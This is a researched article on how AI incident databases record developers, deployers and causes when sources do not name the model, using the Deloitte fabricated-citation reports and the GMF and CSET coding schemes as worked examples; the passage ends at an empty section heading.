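# How AI incident records assign causal responsibility when the model is unknown

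## What an incident record says about cause, and what can be unknown

An AI incident record is a database entry that summarises one harmful or nearly harmful event involving an AI system, such as a self-driving car crash or a fraud that used a cloned voice. A typical entry gives the date, a short description, the parties who built and used the system, and the people harmed. Researchers use collections of these entries to learn which failures recur, and governments use them as evidence when they write rules for AI. Most entries rest on news reports, which often don't name the AI system involved. Whoever writes the entry must then decide what to enter as the developer and how much to claim about why the harm happened.

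### Who keeps the records

The best-known collection is the AI Incident Database, which the nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative maintains with human editors. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) counted more than 750 incidents in it, based on over 3,000 outside reports. The AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) repository, founded by Charlie Pownall, collects similar incidents by a different method. The AI Incident Tracker at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) takes its incidents from the AI Incident Database and uses a language model to sort them into MIT's categories of risk.

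The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which is almost entirely automated. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service called Event Registry groups the day's articles into events. Two OpenAI models then sort about 1,000 AI-related events a day into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to harm) and irrelevant events. When an event enters the monitor, another model writes the title, summary and remaining fields from three top-ranked articles. These fields are written only once, and the monitor adds further articles for only four days. The OECD warns that it does not check the accuracy of the news reports.

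None of these bodies can compel anyone to answer questions. Turri and Dzombak (2022), in *Why We Need to Know More*, contrasted this with American aviation, where the National Transportation Safety Board investigates the accidents in its files. At the time, the US government ran no AI incident database, and companies could choose whether to disclose AI incidents. Lawmakers have since begun to impose reporting duties, such as the requirement in the European Union's AI Act to report serious incidents to national authorities. But the public collections still depend on press reports, court filings and company statements, and a reporter can publish a story about a chatbot inventing a source without knowing the version number.

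Listing an event also implies a stronger causal claim in some collections than in others. The AI Incident Database accepts alleged harms and near-harms in which an AI system "is implicated", so an event can be listed before anyone has established what caused the harm. The OECD's written definition is stricter, because it requires that the development, use or malfunction of an AI system lead to the harm "directly or indirectly". Every incident in the OECD monitor therefore carries a causal claim, which a language model generates from news reports.

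### Roles, causes and blame

The developer is the person or organisation that built, trained or supplied the AI system. The deployer is whoever chose, operated or used it in the setting where the harm occurred. An infrastructure provider, such as a cloud company or social platform, hosts, serves or carries the system or its output. The implicated system is the product, model or class of technology that, according to the record, was involved in the event. An editor who enters a name under one of these headings makes an attribution, which is a statement that the party or system played that role. Collections differ in the attributions they record. In Turri and Dzombak's comparison, the AI Incident Database had separate fields for the system's developer and the party responsible for it, while AIAAIC had a single field for "operator(s)".

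Anything that plays a role in an event bears some causal responsibility for it, which is different from being at fault or legally liable. Suppose a pharmacy uses a translation program to print Spanish labels. The program leaves the English word "once" untranslated, and in Spanish "once" means eleven. The pharmacist, who doesn't read Spanish, hands over the bottle without asking anyone to check the label. The patient takes eleven tablets and falls ill.

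The usual test of causal responsibility is the but-for test: would the harm have happened but for this act or condition? But for the program's slip, the patient would have taken one tablet. But for the missing check, someone would have caught the slip. Both pass, so both are causes, and the test gives no ground for calling either of them the main one. Now add that the pharmacy was short of staff that afternoon. With more people on duty, a colleague who reads Spanish might have glanced at the label, or might not. The shortage is a contributing factor, a condition or act that made the event more likely or worse without being its only cause. (The term is wide enough to take in the slip and the missing check too.)

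The but-for test has a well-known weakness when either of two causes would have been enough on its own. If the doctor had also mistakenly told the patient to take eleven tablets, the test would count neither the doctor's error nor the program's as a cause, because the overdose would still have happened if only one of them had been avoided.

Fault depends on what each party ought to have done. The pharmacist is at fault if the rules of the profession required a check. The developer may be blameless if it had warned customers not to use the program for medicine labels, although its program was still a cause. Courts decide liability, and the law varies by country. The owner of the pharmacy may have to pay for an employee's mistake without having done anything wrong. An editor who enters a developer's name in a record asserts only that the developer had a role in the incident, though readers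 may well take it for an accusation.

### What can be missing

An editor may not know whether anyone used AI. People faked footnotes and doctored photographs long before chatbots existed, and the finished product is seldom enough to tell how it was made.

The model may be unknown even when AI use is clear. The AI Incident Database lists such events on its *Unknown large language model developer* page, including the May 2025 bombing of a fertility clinic in Palm Springs. The editors name two men as deployers because records reportedly showed a chatbot answering questions about explosives, but they don't name the chatbot.

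The deployer can be the unknown party instead. The same page lists a romance fraud in which a woman lost NZ$375,000 to someone who posed as the actor Martin Henderson, allegedly using AI-generated voice messages. The victim is identified by a pseudonym, and the deployer is listed as an "unknown scammer".

Last, an editor may know the system and the people involved and still not know why the harm followed. In the Palm Springs case, a full chat log that named the model would not show whether the attack would have gone ahead without the chatbot. Turri and Dzombak use terms from genetics to describe the general problem. Incident taxonomies, the fixed sets of categories that coders use, rely on "phenotypical" features, which anyone can observe, and so make it hard to find the "genotypical" ones, the underlying conditions. They suggest that a coder may need the system's inputs and outputs, its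 training data or its weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour) to find those conditions.

Paeth and colleagues sort missing facts by whether anybody could still supply them. Some facts are merely unavailable to the recorder, as when the company knows which model it ran but the newspaper did not print it. Others are unattainable, meaning nobody can recover them. The operator's logs may never have captured the relevant exchange, or someone may have destroyed or corrupted them. A customer may have altered the system or joined it to other software, so that its developer has no fixed version to examine. Paeth and colleagues add that the causal link itself can be unattainable, because a but-for claim concerns events that never took place. This applies to a bomber's decision, which nobody can rerun, but not to the pharmacy's label, which anyone can feed to the translation program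 again.

A legal duty to report cannot produce unattainable facts, and it brings out only some of the unavailable ones. Paeth and colleagues point out that developers and deployers know more than outsiders, but their knowledge may still be imperfect and insufficient. A deployer that reaches a model through another firm's software may not know which version answered, and the developer may not know what the customer did with the answer. Reports that companies file confidentially with a regulator do not help the editors of a public database. Paeth and colleagues do not see these gaps as a reason to abandon incident reporting, since aviation and cybersecurity reporting have long had similar ones.

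### The Deloitte report

In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) hired the consultancy Deloitte to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, a partly automated scheme that penalises welfare recipients who fail to meet their obligations. Deloitte delivered its final report on 4 July 2025 under a contract worth about A$440,000. On 22 August a journalist told the department that the report cited works that did not exist. The journalist's enquiry, which DEWR (2025) later released, listed two books attributed to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, who confirmed that neither was real, and an article attributed to Carolyn Adams that appeared not to exist. A second enquiry five days later, included in further papers from DEWR (2025), concerned a quotation from a judge. Deloitte had cited paragraphs 25 and 26 of a court order in the Amato case, a challenge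 to an earlier welfare debt scheme, but the order had no such paragraphs.

The AI Incident Database filed the affair as Incident 1193, listing Deloitte as the deployer, along with an "Unknown large language model developer" and an "Unknown large language model". The entry fairly reflected public knowledge in August 2025. If anything, it overstated what was known, because the use of AI was still only suspected.

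Deloitte's corrected version, dated 26 September, appeared on the department's website in early October. The accompanying notice from DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) described "a small number of corrections to references and footnotes" and did not mention AI. But the corrected report, Deloitte's *Targeted Compliance Framework Final Report* (2025), did name an OpenAI model. Its table of methods included a new passage about a tool chain based on "Azure OpenAI GPT-4o", which the department licensed and hosted on its own tenancy, or separate portion, of Microsoft's Azure cloud service.

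However, the passage names that model for a different job and does not concern citations. Deloitte had used the tool chain to help assess whether the welfare system's code could be matched to its business requirements. In an Australian Financial Review article, preserved as RealKM's *Deloitte AI report* (2025), the academic Chris Rudge nevertheless concluded from the new passage and the nature of the errors that AI hallucinations (plausible falsehoods produced by a model) had caused the errors. The OECD's *Deloitte Refunds Australia After AI-Generated Report Errors* (2025) also specified the model, attributing the errors to "hallucinations from OpenAI's GPT-4o". The model that wrote this summary had only news articles to work from, which probably explains the unsupported attribution.

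Deloitte (2025) had given a better account a month earlier, in a confidential letter of 2 September to Australia's Department of Finance. It explained that its staff had used generative AI for two more tasks at the end of the project. They used it to shorten a prepared summary of the Amato case, and to complete the source list and draft citations and format them to match a style guide. For both tasks they used ChatGPT and MyAssist, a platform Deloitte had built on OpenAI's models.

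| Tool | Model | Where it ran | What Deloitte used it for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code-analysis tool chain | GPT-4o | The department's Azure tenancy | Matching system code to requirements |
| MyAssist | GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o | A private cloud that Deloitte managed | Citations and the case summary |
| ChatGPT | No version given | No location given | Citations and the case summary |

The letter settles some of the unknowns. Deloitte was the deployer for the tasks that went wrong and the developer of MyAssist. OpenAI developed the models. Microsoft, whose Azure service supplied the models in MyAssist, was an infrastructure provider. The department had agreed to AI for code analysis only. GPT-4o may have invented the books, as the OECD's summary says, but GPT-3.5 Turbo or whatever model was behind ChatGPT may have done so instead. "ChatGPT" is also ambiguous, because Deloitte's letter describes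 the department's tool chain as based on ChatGPT. HRD's *Deloitte's AI mess just got worse* quotes an internal email that contrasts the restricted GPT-4o tool with ChatGPT as an open one, so "ChatGPT" more likely means the public product.

Deloitte told the Department of Finance that an investigation had confirmed the AI tools as the source of the errors, and that human reviewers had corrected some and missed others. In October its chief executive apologised to DEWR, and Deloitte (2025) accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". The invention of the sources and the failure to catch it both pass the but-for test. A coder might add DEWR's own check of the references as a weaker contributing factor. Three days before delivery, a DEWR official sent Deloitte a list of twelve faults in the references, all of them broken links or page-number problems, but did not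 ask whether the works existed. MIT's machine-applied classification of *Incident 1193* in the AI Incident Database lists only "AI" as the main cause.

Deloitte's explanation deserves some caution because it comes from the party with the most to lose. The firm told the Department of Finance that it had informed DEWR of the cause of the errors. DEWR denied this, and Deloitte withdrew the statement ten days after making it. HRD reports a more basic objection from Rudge. The corrected version sometimes replaced one false reference with five or more real ones, which suggested to him that the original claims had never rested on a particular source. If he is right, the problem began before anyone used a chatbot to tidy the footnotes. The prompts, if anyone kept them, might show whether it did.

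The consequences were based on the contract rather than the chain of causes. DEWR demanded the return of the final instalment, A$97,587.11, and Paoli (2025) reported that Deloitte would make a partial refund. By December 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025), the Department of Finance was reviewing Deloitte's place on the government's list of approved suppliers.

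The letters are public because the client was a government department, subject to freedom-of-information law. If Deloitte had written the same report for a bank, the model's name would probably still be unavailable. The disclosure has made little difference to the AI Incident Database. In August 2026 its entry gave the developer as "Large language model developers" and the system as "Large language models". This wording drops the admission that the developer and system are unknown, but does not identify either one. The five reports under the entry are all press and web articles, and do not include Deloitte's letter.

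There are four competing views on what a record should contain in such a case. The most cautious is that editors should write down only what their sources establish and mark the rest as unknown. The second is that coders with technical knowledge should infer the likely cause and attach a confidence label, such as "known" or "potential". The third is that the companies involved should be required to report the cause, since they hold the logs and the contracts. The fourth is that an independent investigator with the power to demand evidence from every party should determine the cause.

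## The view that a record should state only what its sources establish

*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) contains detailed rules for how editors should describe an event under the most cautious of the four views. Its governing principle is that the database records public allegations of harm without deciding whether each one is true. Version 2, the current text, is dated 1 October 2026.

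The case for this view rests on the limits of editors' sources. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) noted that most reports came from the popular press. To accommodate uncertain and incomplete reporting, it proposed defining an incident as an "alleged" harm in which an AI system "is implicated", and the 2026 guide keeps both words. An editor with a newspaper article can establish that the newspaper printed a claim, and perhaps that a company confirmed it, but can't inspect a server log or question an engineer. If the editor goes no further than the article, any reader can check the record against it, and a court or regulator with better evidence can address the question of cause.

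Naming the wrong developer also does more harm than leaving the name out. An editor can add a missing name as soon as a source supplies it, but a wrong name counts against a company in public, and other people copy it. The OECD monitor made this kind of error when its summary of the Deloitte affair attributed the false citations to GPT-4o. Under Atherton and McGregor's rules, an editor could have written only that an academic had blamed AI. The rules for missing names matter a good deal because almost half of reported incidents have unknown developers, according to the MIT Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*.

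### Editing a record when nobody has named the model

In April 2025, someone sent firefighters in Manila a photograph of a burning truck. Four fire trucks went out and found the vehicle intact. An AI image generator had apparently made the photograph. The AI Incident Database lists the event as Incident 1197 on its *Unknown actor* page because nobody has identified the sender. Nobody has named the image generator either.

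An editor must first decide whether the event belongs in the database. Atherton and McGregor set five questions:

1. Is there a specific event?
2. Is an AI system identifiable? The exact model may be unknown, but a source must establish that some AI capability was involved.
3. Did the AI system help to cause the harm?
4. Is there harm, or a credible near miss, beyond ordinary inconvenience?
5. Does at least one source support the essentials, so that the editor can express any doubt without speculating?

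The Manila case easily passes the first and fourth questions. The answer to the second depends on who judged the photograph to be AI-generated and how, since Atherton and McGregor warn that a detection tool's output may not be enough to state this as fact. For the third, the editor applies the but-for test loosely, asking whether the harm would probably have occurred "in substantially the same way" without the AI system. A hoaxer could have sent an old photograph of another fire, so the answer depends on how strictly the editor reads that phrase.

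The view is therefore less strict than its principle suggests. Editors don't adjudicate causes, yet they can't open a record without making a counterfactual judgement about cause. Atherton and McGregor don't require the system to be the main cause, and they don't take "implicated" to mean that anyone has proved a defect or broken the law. But the judgement is still an inference, and as Paeth and colleagues pointed out, sometimes nobody can verify it.

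The editor then fills in four fields: the alleged developer, the alleged deployer, the alleged harmed or nearly harmed parties, and the implicated systems. All four draw on one shared list of entities, so an entity's role depends on which field the editor puts it in. For example, OpenAI belongs under developer and ChatGPT under systems.

Where the evidence allows, the editor enters both a specific name and a reusable class. For a crash involving a Waymo car, the editor would enter "Waymo LLC" and "Automated driving system developers". The name makes the record precise, and the class lets a researcher find similar events involving other companies. The class must describe what the party did in this incident rather than in some other context.

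When no source names the system or its developer, the record lists only their classes. The Manila entry lists "Image generation technology developers" as the developer and "Image generation technology" as the system. If the sources had established only that some generative tool was involved, the entry would list the broader "Generative AI developers" instead. If the sender later named an app, the editor would add the app and its maker and keep the classes.

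The deployer field is harder to fill. The entry lists "Unknown actor", which Atherton and McGregor now forbid. They accept a class such as "scammers" or "social media users" if the sources support it. But whoever alerted the firefighters may have made the picture, or may have seen it online and believed it. The sources therefore don't support "synthetic media creators", and the editor should leave the field blank.

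The last step is the editor's note, a short free-text field. In Atherton and McGregor's template for this situation, the editor attributes the claim of AI involvement to a source and adds that nobody has publicly identified the model or developer. But the note is optional, and they ask editors to use it sparingly.

### The ban on guessing the developer

Editors often have some basis for guessing the developer, but Atherton and McGregor rule out naming one on the basis of an image's glossy look, a chatbot's dominance of the market, or a law firm's list of clients.

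Each of these clues is weaker than it looks. A user can ask one image generator to imitate the look of another. A law firm may represent an AI company and still write its briefs with a competitor's product. Market share is the most tempting clue because it would often identify the right company. Suppose one company supplies 60 per cent of the image generators in use, and misuse is exactly proportional to market share. Editors who named that company in a hundred unattributed cases would be wrong about forty times. Their database would also list all one hundred under that company, and a researcher might cite the total as evidence that its product was unusually dangerous.

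A second Deloitte case shows how easily a guess could enter a record. In May 2025 the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador released a health workforce plan written by the firm. The Independent's *Major N.L. healthcare report contains errors likely generated by A.I* (2025) identified at least four citations in the plan to research that did not exist or appeared not to exist. Deloitte Canada told Fortune that it had used AI "to support a small number of research citations" but named no product (*Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report*, 2025). Both articles mention Azure OpenAI only in connection with the earlier Australian report, so naming it in a record of the Canadian case would be a guess.

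The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1286* (2025) nevertheless lists OpenAI as the developer and Microsoft Azure OpenAI Service as the system. The only other source under the entry is the province's announcement of the plan, published six months before the errors became known. An editor probably copied the tool's name from the Australian case. The guess may be correct, but the letterhead of Deloitte (2025) describes the firm's national members as legally separate and independent, and they may well use different tools.

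The Newfoundland entry has no confidence label, so a reader can't distinguish its guess about the developer from a name that came from a source. A critic could argue that banning even labeled guesses discards evidence. If OpenAI is the most likely developer, a record that names it with a confidence label is more informative than one that omits it.

### From "unknown" tags to classes and blanks

Editors used to create an "unknown" entity for almost every missing party. In a 2025 copy of the AI Incident Database, the record of a romance fraud by someone posing as the actor Martin Henderson had eight such entities: three developers (of a language model, voice-cloning technology and deepfake technology), the three corresponding systems, and two separate tags for the scammer.

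The AI Incident Database treats each tag as if it were an actual organisation or product, with its own page and incident count. Its *Unknown AI developers* page therefore combines the makers of unrelated tools into a single apparent actor, linked to a fake video of a Moldovan minister and to fraud by a Mexican cartel. The page also lists everyone who appears in the same incidents as "related entities", including the cartel and the government of Moldova.

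Some of the roles are wrong as well. In Incident 810, neo-Nazi accounts spread AI-generated propaganda on TikTok. The record lists the accounts as developer and "Unknown AI developers" as deployer, which is surely the wrong way round. Anyone who counted deployers would have included unidentified toolmakers.

Variant wordings split the counts further. The developer field has held "Unknown deepfake technology developer", the AI Incident Database's *Unnamed deepfake technology developers* and *Unknown deepfake technology creators*, and the plain class "Deepfake technology developers". A researcher would have to find all four to count the cases.

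Atherton and McGregor conclude that generic "unknown" tags convey little and distort the counts. They put these tags first in their order for auditing old entries, ahead of duplicates and misplaced products. Editors should replace each tag with a class that the sources support, or remove it. This should be a planned project with a recoverable record of changes, so that readers don't mistake a change in tagging for a change in the incidents themselves. Tags for some anonymous victims may stay, since a label such as "Unnamed Guelph, Ontario woman" protects a real person's identity.

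The cleanup began before Version 2 appeared, as the change to the Australian Deloitte entry shows. The AI Incident Database has merged its "unknown deepfake creators" label into *Deepfake creators*, and the old web address now leads to that page. The page still lists the creators as both developer and deployer in a case about the late actor Robin Williams's voice, although Atherton and McGregor classify such creators as deployers only.

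### What a blank or a class can hide

A blank developer field can mean at least three things: the sources don't name the developer, the editor didn't look, or the information can't be recovered. Atherton and McGregor don't require editors who revise old entries to research the systems missing from them, so a researcher who finds a blank in an older record can't tell whether anyone tried to fill it.

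According to the guide, an empty "unknown" tag carries no useful information. This is largely right about the three meanings of "unknown", since "Unknown large language model developer" didn't show whether the name was unpublished or unrecoverable. But the tag did show that an editor had considered the field and had no name to enter, which a blank field doesn't show.

The old tag occasionally gave readers more information. Cotton Sandstorm, an Iranian state-sponsored hacking group, reportedly used AI in its influence campaigns. The AI Incident Database's *Unknown generative AI tools* page shows that editors linked the case to four named products, including the voice changer Voicemod and the speech generator Murf AI, and to unknown tools. The extra tag suggests that the list of products is incomplete, but the list will look complete if editors delete the tag without adding a note.

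Class tags have a different weakness. Editors add them whether or not they have a name, so a tag doesn't show that a name is missing. For example, the AI Incident Database's *Deepfake technology developers* page includes the case of fake nude images of students at a New Jersey high school, even though the case description identifies the app Clothoff as an alleged system.

In the developer field, a class on its own also adds very little information. If the system is a large language model, a developer of large language models built it, so "Large language model developers" repeats the systems field. The objection to "unknown" tags applies here almost as strongly. A class is more useful for deployers, since "scammers" and "law firms" add information that the name of the technology does not.

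Deleting the word "unknown" from a tag can turn a doubt into an assertion. Incident 999, on the AI Incident Database's *Unknown generative AI developers* page, concerns criminals who hijacked Instagram business accounts through a fake support chat. According to its description, the chatbot may have been a person typing. An editor who changed the tag to "Generative AI developers" would be claiming that a generative AI system was involved. Under Atherton and McGregor's rules, the field should be blank, and under their second inclusion question, the entry may not belong in the collection.

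A separate status field would solve most of these problems. Editors could mark a name as "not stated in sources", "searched for and not found" or "not recoverable" without adding the mark to the list of entities or inflating any entity's count. The note template can hold some of the same information, but researchers can't sort hundreds of entries by an optional sentence.

### "Alleged" and "reportedly"

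On this view, the wording of titles and descriptions should also show how strong the evidence is. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to write "allegedly", "reportedly" or "purportedly" when a claim rests on a source's allegation or a pending lawsuit. If a company admits the event, editors should state it directly but stay cautious about any cause or harm still in dispute. They may also directly state a formal finding by a court or regulator. After a settlement without an admission, they should still describe the wrongdoing as alleged.

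Used this way, the words would let a reader separate accusations from admissions and findings. But the three adverbs don't distinguish between kinds of weak evidence. "Reportedly" normally means that someone has published a claim, and "allegedly" that someone has made an accusation. The guide offers them as alternatives, so the reader can't tell from the adverb whether a claim comes from a careful investigation or an opponent's lawsuit.

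Editors also use these words too widely. In the Manila description, the fire trucks "reportedly" arrived, the photograph had "purportedly" been AI-generated, and the false alarm "allegedly" wasted resources. The origin of the photograph is in doubt and the arrival of four fire trucks hardly is, yet the editors hedged both in the same way. The title of the Australian Deloitte entry in the AI Incident Database begins "Purportedly Taxpayer-Funded Deloitte Report", which casts doubt on the public funding, though nobody disputes it.

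The word "Alleged" also precedes the line naming the developer and deployer on both Deloitte entries. For Newfoundland, the line reads "Alleged: OpenAI developed an AI system deployed by Deloitte", but none of the news reports under that entry contains this allegation. Because "Alleged" is supposed to mark a claim made by someone other than the editor, using it here hides the fact that the editor guessed.

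### When the evidence changes

Later reporting sometimes undermines the basis of a record. A forensic report may turn out to be forged, or experts may dispute a finding that a video was a deepfake. Atherton and McGregor tell editors in such cases to stop adding material or to revise the entry to reflect the doubt. Editors should not keep a confident claim about AI merely because an earlier source made it. If no evidence of AI involvement remains, they may have to reclassify the entry or remove it from the incident collection.

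This is an advantage over the OECD monitor, whose models write each summary only once. But the rule takes effect only when an editor notices the new report, and researchers who downloaded the database earlier will still have the old claim. Atherton and McGregor advise researchers to record the date of their copy for a related reason, since merging tags can change the totals even when no incidents are added.

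In the Australian Deloitte case, the evidence grew stronger in stages. The deployer is Deloitte throughout. Strictly applied, the rules give roughly these results for the rest of the record:

| Evidence | Developer | Implicated systems | Wording about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicions in the press, August 2025 | Blank | Generative AI systems, at most | Attributed to an academic |
| Corrected report, October 2025 | Large language model developers | Large language models | Use of AI stated as fact, its link to the errors still alleged |
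| Deloitte's letter to the Department of Finance | OpenAI and Deloitte, with the class | ChatGPT and MyAssist, with the class | AI errors stated as Deloitte's admission |

At the first stage, the evidence was an inference. According to an article preserved in the AI Incident Database, Chris Rudge could find no source for a judge's supposed words and concluded that AI had generated them. Since the database accepts allegations, an editor could open a record on this basis, but only if the record attributed the claim to Rudge.

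The corrected report established that Deloitte had used GPT-4o, though for another task. The Guardian's *Deloitte to pay money back to Albanese government after using AI* (2025) noted that the firm had not attributed the errors to AI. An anonymous source in the Australian Financial Review's *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report* (2025) described an internal review that found human error and reached no conclusion about AI. Atherton and McGregor warn that an apology may not establish every allegation, and Deloitte's apology to DEWR did not mention AI, so it does not settle AI's role. On the press evidence, the rules therefore require the classes now in the entry, even though some of the attached articles name an OpenAI model.

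In the letter, Deloitte blamed the AI tools for the citation errors, which contradicts the anonymous account. Atherton and McGregor rank company disclosures among the best sources for a record, but warn that institutions may protect themselves when they describe their own responsibility. But Deloitte had little reason to mislead anyone about the names of its own tools. With the letter, an editor could enter both tools without guessing and explain in the note that nobody has established which model wrote which citation.

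In August 2026, however, the entry was still at the second stage. DEWR had also replaced the corrected report with another version on 3 February 2026. The rules allowed a fuller record, but someone had to find the letter and add it.

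## The view that coders should infer the likely cause and mark their confidence

The second view is that people who understand the technology should make an informed guess about the cause and mark it as a guess. Few incidents produce a document like Deloitte's letter, so if editors wait for one, most records will never explain why the system failed.

Pittaras and McGregor, in *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents*, made the fullest case for this view at a workshop in February 2023. They accepted that outsiders seldom know the exact cause of an AI failure, but argued that experts can often narrow it down from the system's task, its probable design and earlier failures of similar systems. They built a scheme for doing this called Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF).

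McGregor also co-wrote the cautious editing guide, and the AI Incident Database accommodates both approaches. The guide's ban on guessing applies to developers' names, while GMF labels describe kinds of technology and failure and are stored in separate fields. According to the database's *List of taxonomies*, the contributors of each coding scheme are responsible for its content.

### From the system's goal to its likely failure

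GMF has three lists of labels. Goals are tasks, such as "Translation" or "Face Recognition". Methods and technologies describe how someone built the system, for example with a "Transformer" (the design behind most large language models). Failure causes are technical, such as "Concept Drift", which happens when the world changes after training and the patterns the system learned no longer hold. Outsiders nearly always know the goal and can often find out the method, but the failure usually takes expert analysis. The coder therefore works from the goal towards the failure:

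1. Read the reports and label the system's goal.
2. Retrieve earlier incidents with the same goal, along with the methods that coders recorded for them.
3. Gather what specialists know about such systems.
4. Choose the likely methods.
5. Search again for earlier incidents, this time by method.
6. Choose the likely failure causes, using the reports, the earlier incidents and the specialists' knowledge.

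The coder attaches passages from the reports to each label, explains the choice in a comment, and marks the label "known" or "potential". The AI Incident Database's *GMF* page defines a known failure as one that "almost certainly" contributed to the incident and a potential failure as one that "probably" did.

The label "known" is misleading because a GMF coder may apply it to a cause that no source states, if the evidence and the coder's own expertise make that cause nearly certain. An editor following the cautious guide would need a source for the claim. The passages and comments partly make up for this, because they let a reader see which step of the reasoning to dispute. Paeth and colleagues add that later reviewers can upgrade or downgrade a label.

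### The mistranslated "good morning"

Pittaras and McGregor illustrate the method with Incident 72. A Palestinian man posted "good morning" in Arabic on Facebook, whose software translated it as "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English. Israeli police arrested him by mistake.

The coder takes the goal, "Translation", directly from the reports and can use it to find two earlier incidents. In one, Google Translate had paired "he" with "hardworking" and "she" with "lazy". In the other, a Chinese app had translated "black foreigner" as a racial slur. Specialists can then explain how translation systems represent text and why they struggle with languages that have little training data.

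The methods in the example are "Neural Network" and "Distributional Learning", in which a system learns what a word means from the words that appear around it. "Neural Network" needs hardly any inference, since one report mentioned that Facebook had announced a switch to neural translation in August. The failure causes are "Limited Training Data" and "Distributional Bias", a skew in the data the system learned from. A passage about the difficulty of Arabic's many dialects supports both causes.

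The evidence gets weaker at each step, and it doesn't support marking either failure label as more than "potential". The passage about dialects explains why Arabic translations often go wrong, but not why this one did. Another passage attributes the error to "a software malfunction", which could equally mean a programming error. To decide between these explanations, an engineer would need the version of the system that Facebook was running that day, and probably its training data.

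The police's decision to act on a machine translation also passes the but-for test, but it does not belong in a list of technical failures. Pittaras and McGregor recognise that incidents usually have several kinds of cause, and they planned to add perspectives from ethics, governance and human factors.

### How much of the coding is guesswork

By publication, expert coders had applied the scheme to 41 incidents, or 12.4% of the database. They marked 48.68% of the labels as known and 51.32% as potential. The average incident had 1.20 goals, 2.43 methods and 3.78 failure causes.

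The even split probably makes the causal labels look more certain than they were. If the percentages cover all three lists and the coders were sure of every goal, only about 39% of the method and failure labels were known.

Paeth and colleagues report that 188 incidents, about a quarter of the database, had GMF labels by 2024. Coding an incident took three to five minutes when suitable labels already existed, but 20 to 30 minutes when the coder had to create new ones.

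The counts on the AI Incident Database's GMF page in 2026 show what coders felt sure about. The most common known failure was "Generalization Failure" (68 incidents), where a system copes badly with cases unlike those in its training data, followed by "Unsafe Exposure or Access" (47) and "Lack of Transparency" (42). The most common potential failure was "Limited Dataset" (26), and "Underfitting" (15), where a model has failed to learn the patterns in its data, was also near the top. Coders are surer of labels like "Generalization Failure" partly because those labels explain less. An outsider can see that a car failed to recognise an overturned lorry, but can't see how many overturned lorries were in the training data.

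### CSET's "yes", "no" and "maybe"

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, asks its coders for a smaller inference. In one field of its AI Harm Taxonomy, they record yes, no or maybe for whether the technology can be "directly and clearly linked to the adverse outcome", without having to name the mechanism.

The AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1* page sets three conditions for "yes": the technology played a part in the harm, the coder can trace the harm directly to what the technology did, and with different behaviour the harm "may not have occurred". "No" means that its behaviour cannot be linked to the harm, and "maybe" means that the link is unclear.

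The word "may" makes this easier to satisfy than the but-for test, which uses "would". Incident 72 is a clear "yes". The Palm Springs bombing might have failed without the chatbot, so the answer depends on whether the chatbot's replies about explosives are directly linked to the attack, and "maybe" seems right on the public evidence.

The coder's judgment about causation matters because CSET's definition of AI harm has four elements: an entity that suffered, a harm, an AI system, and a link between the system and the harm. According to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts* page, six of the 15 coded incidents in education met the full definition, compared with 21 of 28 in transport and storage. An incident can fall short on any of the four elements, so these figures don't measure doubt about causation alone.

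CSET's coders are less likely to be wrong than GMF's because they claim less. If they don't know how a system works, they enter "unclear" for its methods. But a "maybe" doesn't identify anything for an engineer to fix. Like a blank developer field, it can also stand for several situations, which a reader can distinguish only from the coder's notes.

### Fault trees written by language models

*Root Cause Analysis of AI Safety Incidents* (Mylius, 2024) proposes using language models to read incident reports and infer possible causes. This would cover far more incidents than human experts could handle. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes the method as fault-tree analysis, which safety engineers have long used for machinery.

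An engineer puts the harm at the top of a fault tree and works down through the events that could have produced it. An AND gate joins events that must all happen, and an OR gate joins alternatives. A tree for Incident 72 might have the wrongful arrest at the top, with an AND gate joining the mistranslation and the failure of the police to check it. An OR gate below the mistranslation would join scarce data on the dialect, skewed data and a programming error.

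A tree is more informative than a flat list of labels. When a GMF record contains both "Distributional Bias" and "Limited Training Data", readers can't tell from the labels alone whether the coder thought both contributed or was unsure which one did. A tree can distinguish these two cases, and it can also include the police.

But a language model can supply plausible branches for any incident, however little the reports contain. It can put scarce data in the fault tree because translation systems commonly have that problem, without any evidence about the system involved. Mylius cautioned that the method has shortcomings. *Facilitating Fault Tree Analysis with Generative AI* (2026) argues that a human analyst should drive the analysis while the model suggests further causes. This would suit incident coding because models are good at suggesting branches that a person has missed, and the person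 can then remove any that no passage in the reports supports.

The AI Incident Tracker at MIT relies more heavily on a language model. It publishes the possible causes that the model has identified for each incident, with a warning to validate any patterns through further analysis. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes the tool that the tracker grew out of. That tool used a version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet to classify incidents and justify each decision in a short note. It also rated whether the reports held enough information, but it gave one confidence rating to the whole incident, whereas GMF has one for each label. In spot-checks, the tool's severity rating differed from a human's by one or two points for about 20% of incidents.

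MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) compared eight models with two human reviewers on ten incidents. On broad causal categories, such as whether the harm was intentional, every model matched the reviewers' agreed answers more often than the two reviewers had matched each other. The pilot did not test the lists of possible causes. The reviewers worked from the same reports as the models and were told to ignore anything else they knew, so the result shows that models read reports much as people do, and both would repeat a newspaper's mistake about the cause.

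### How guesses can mislead

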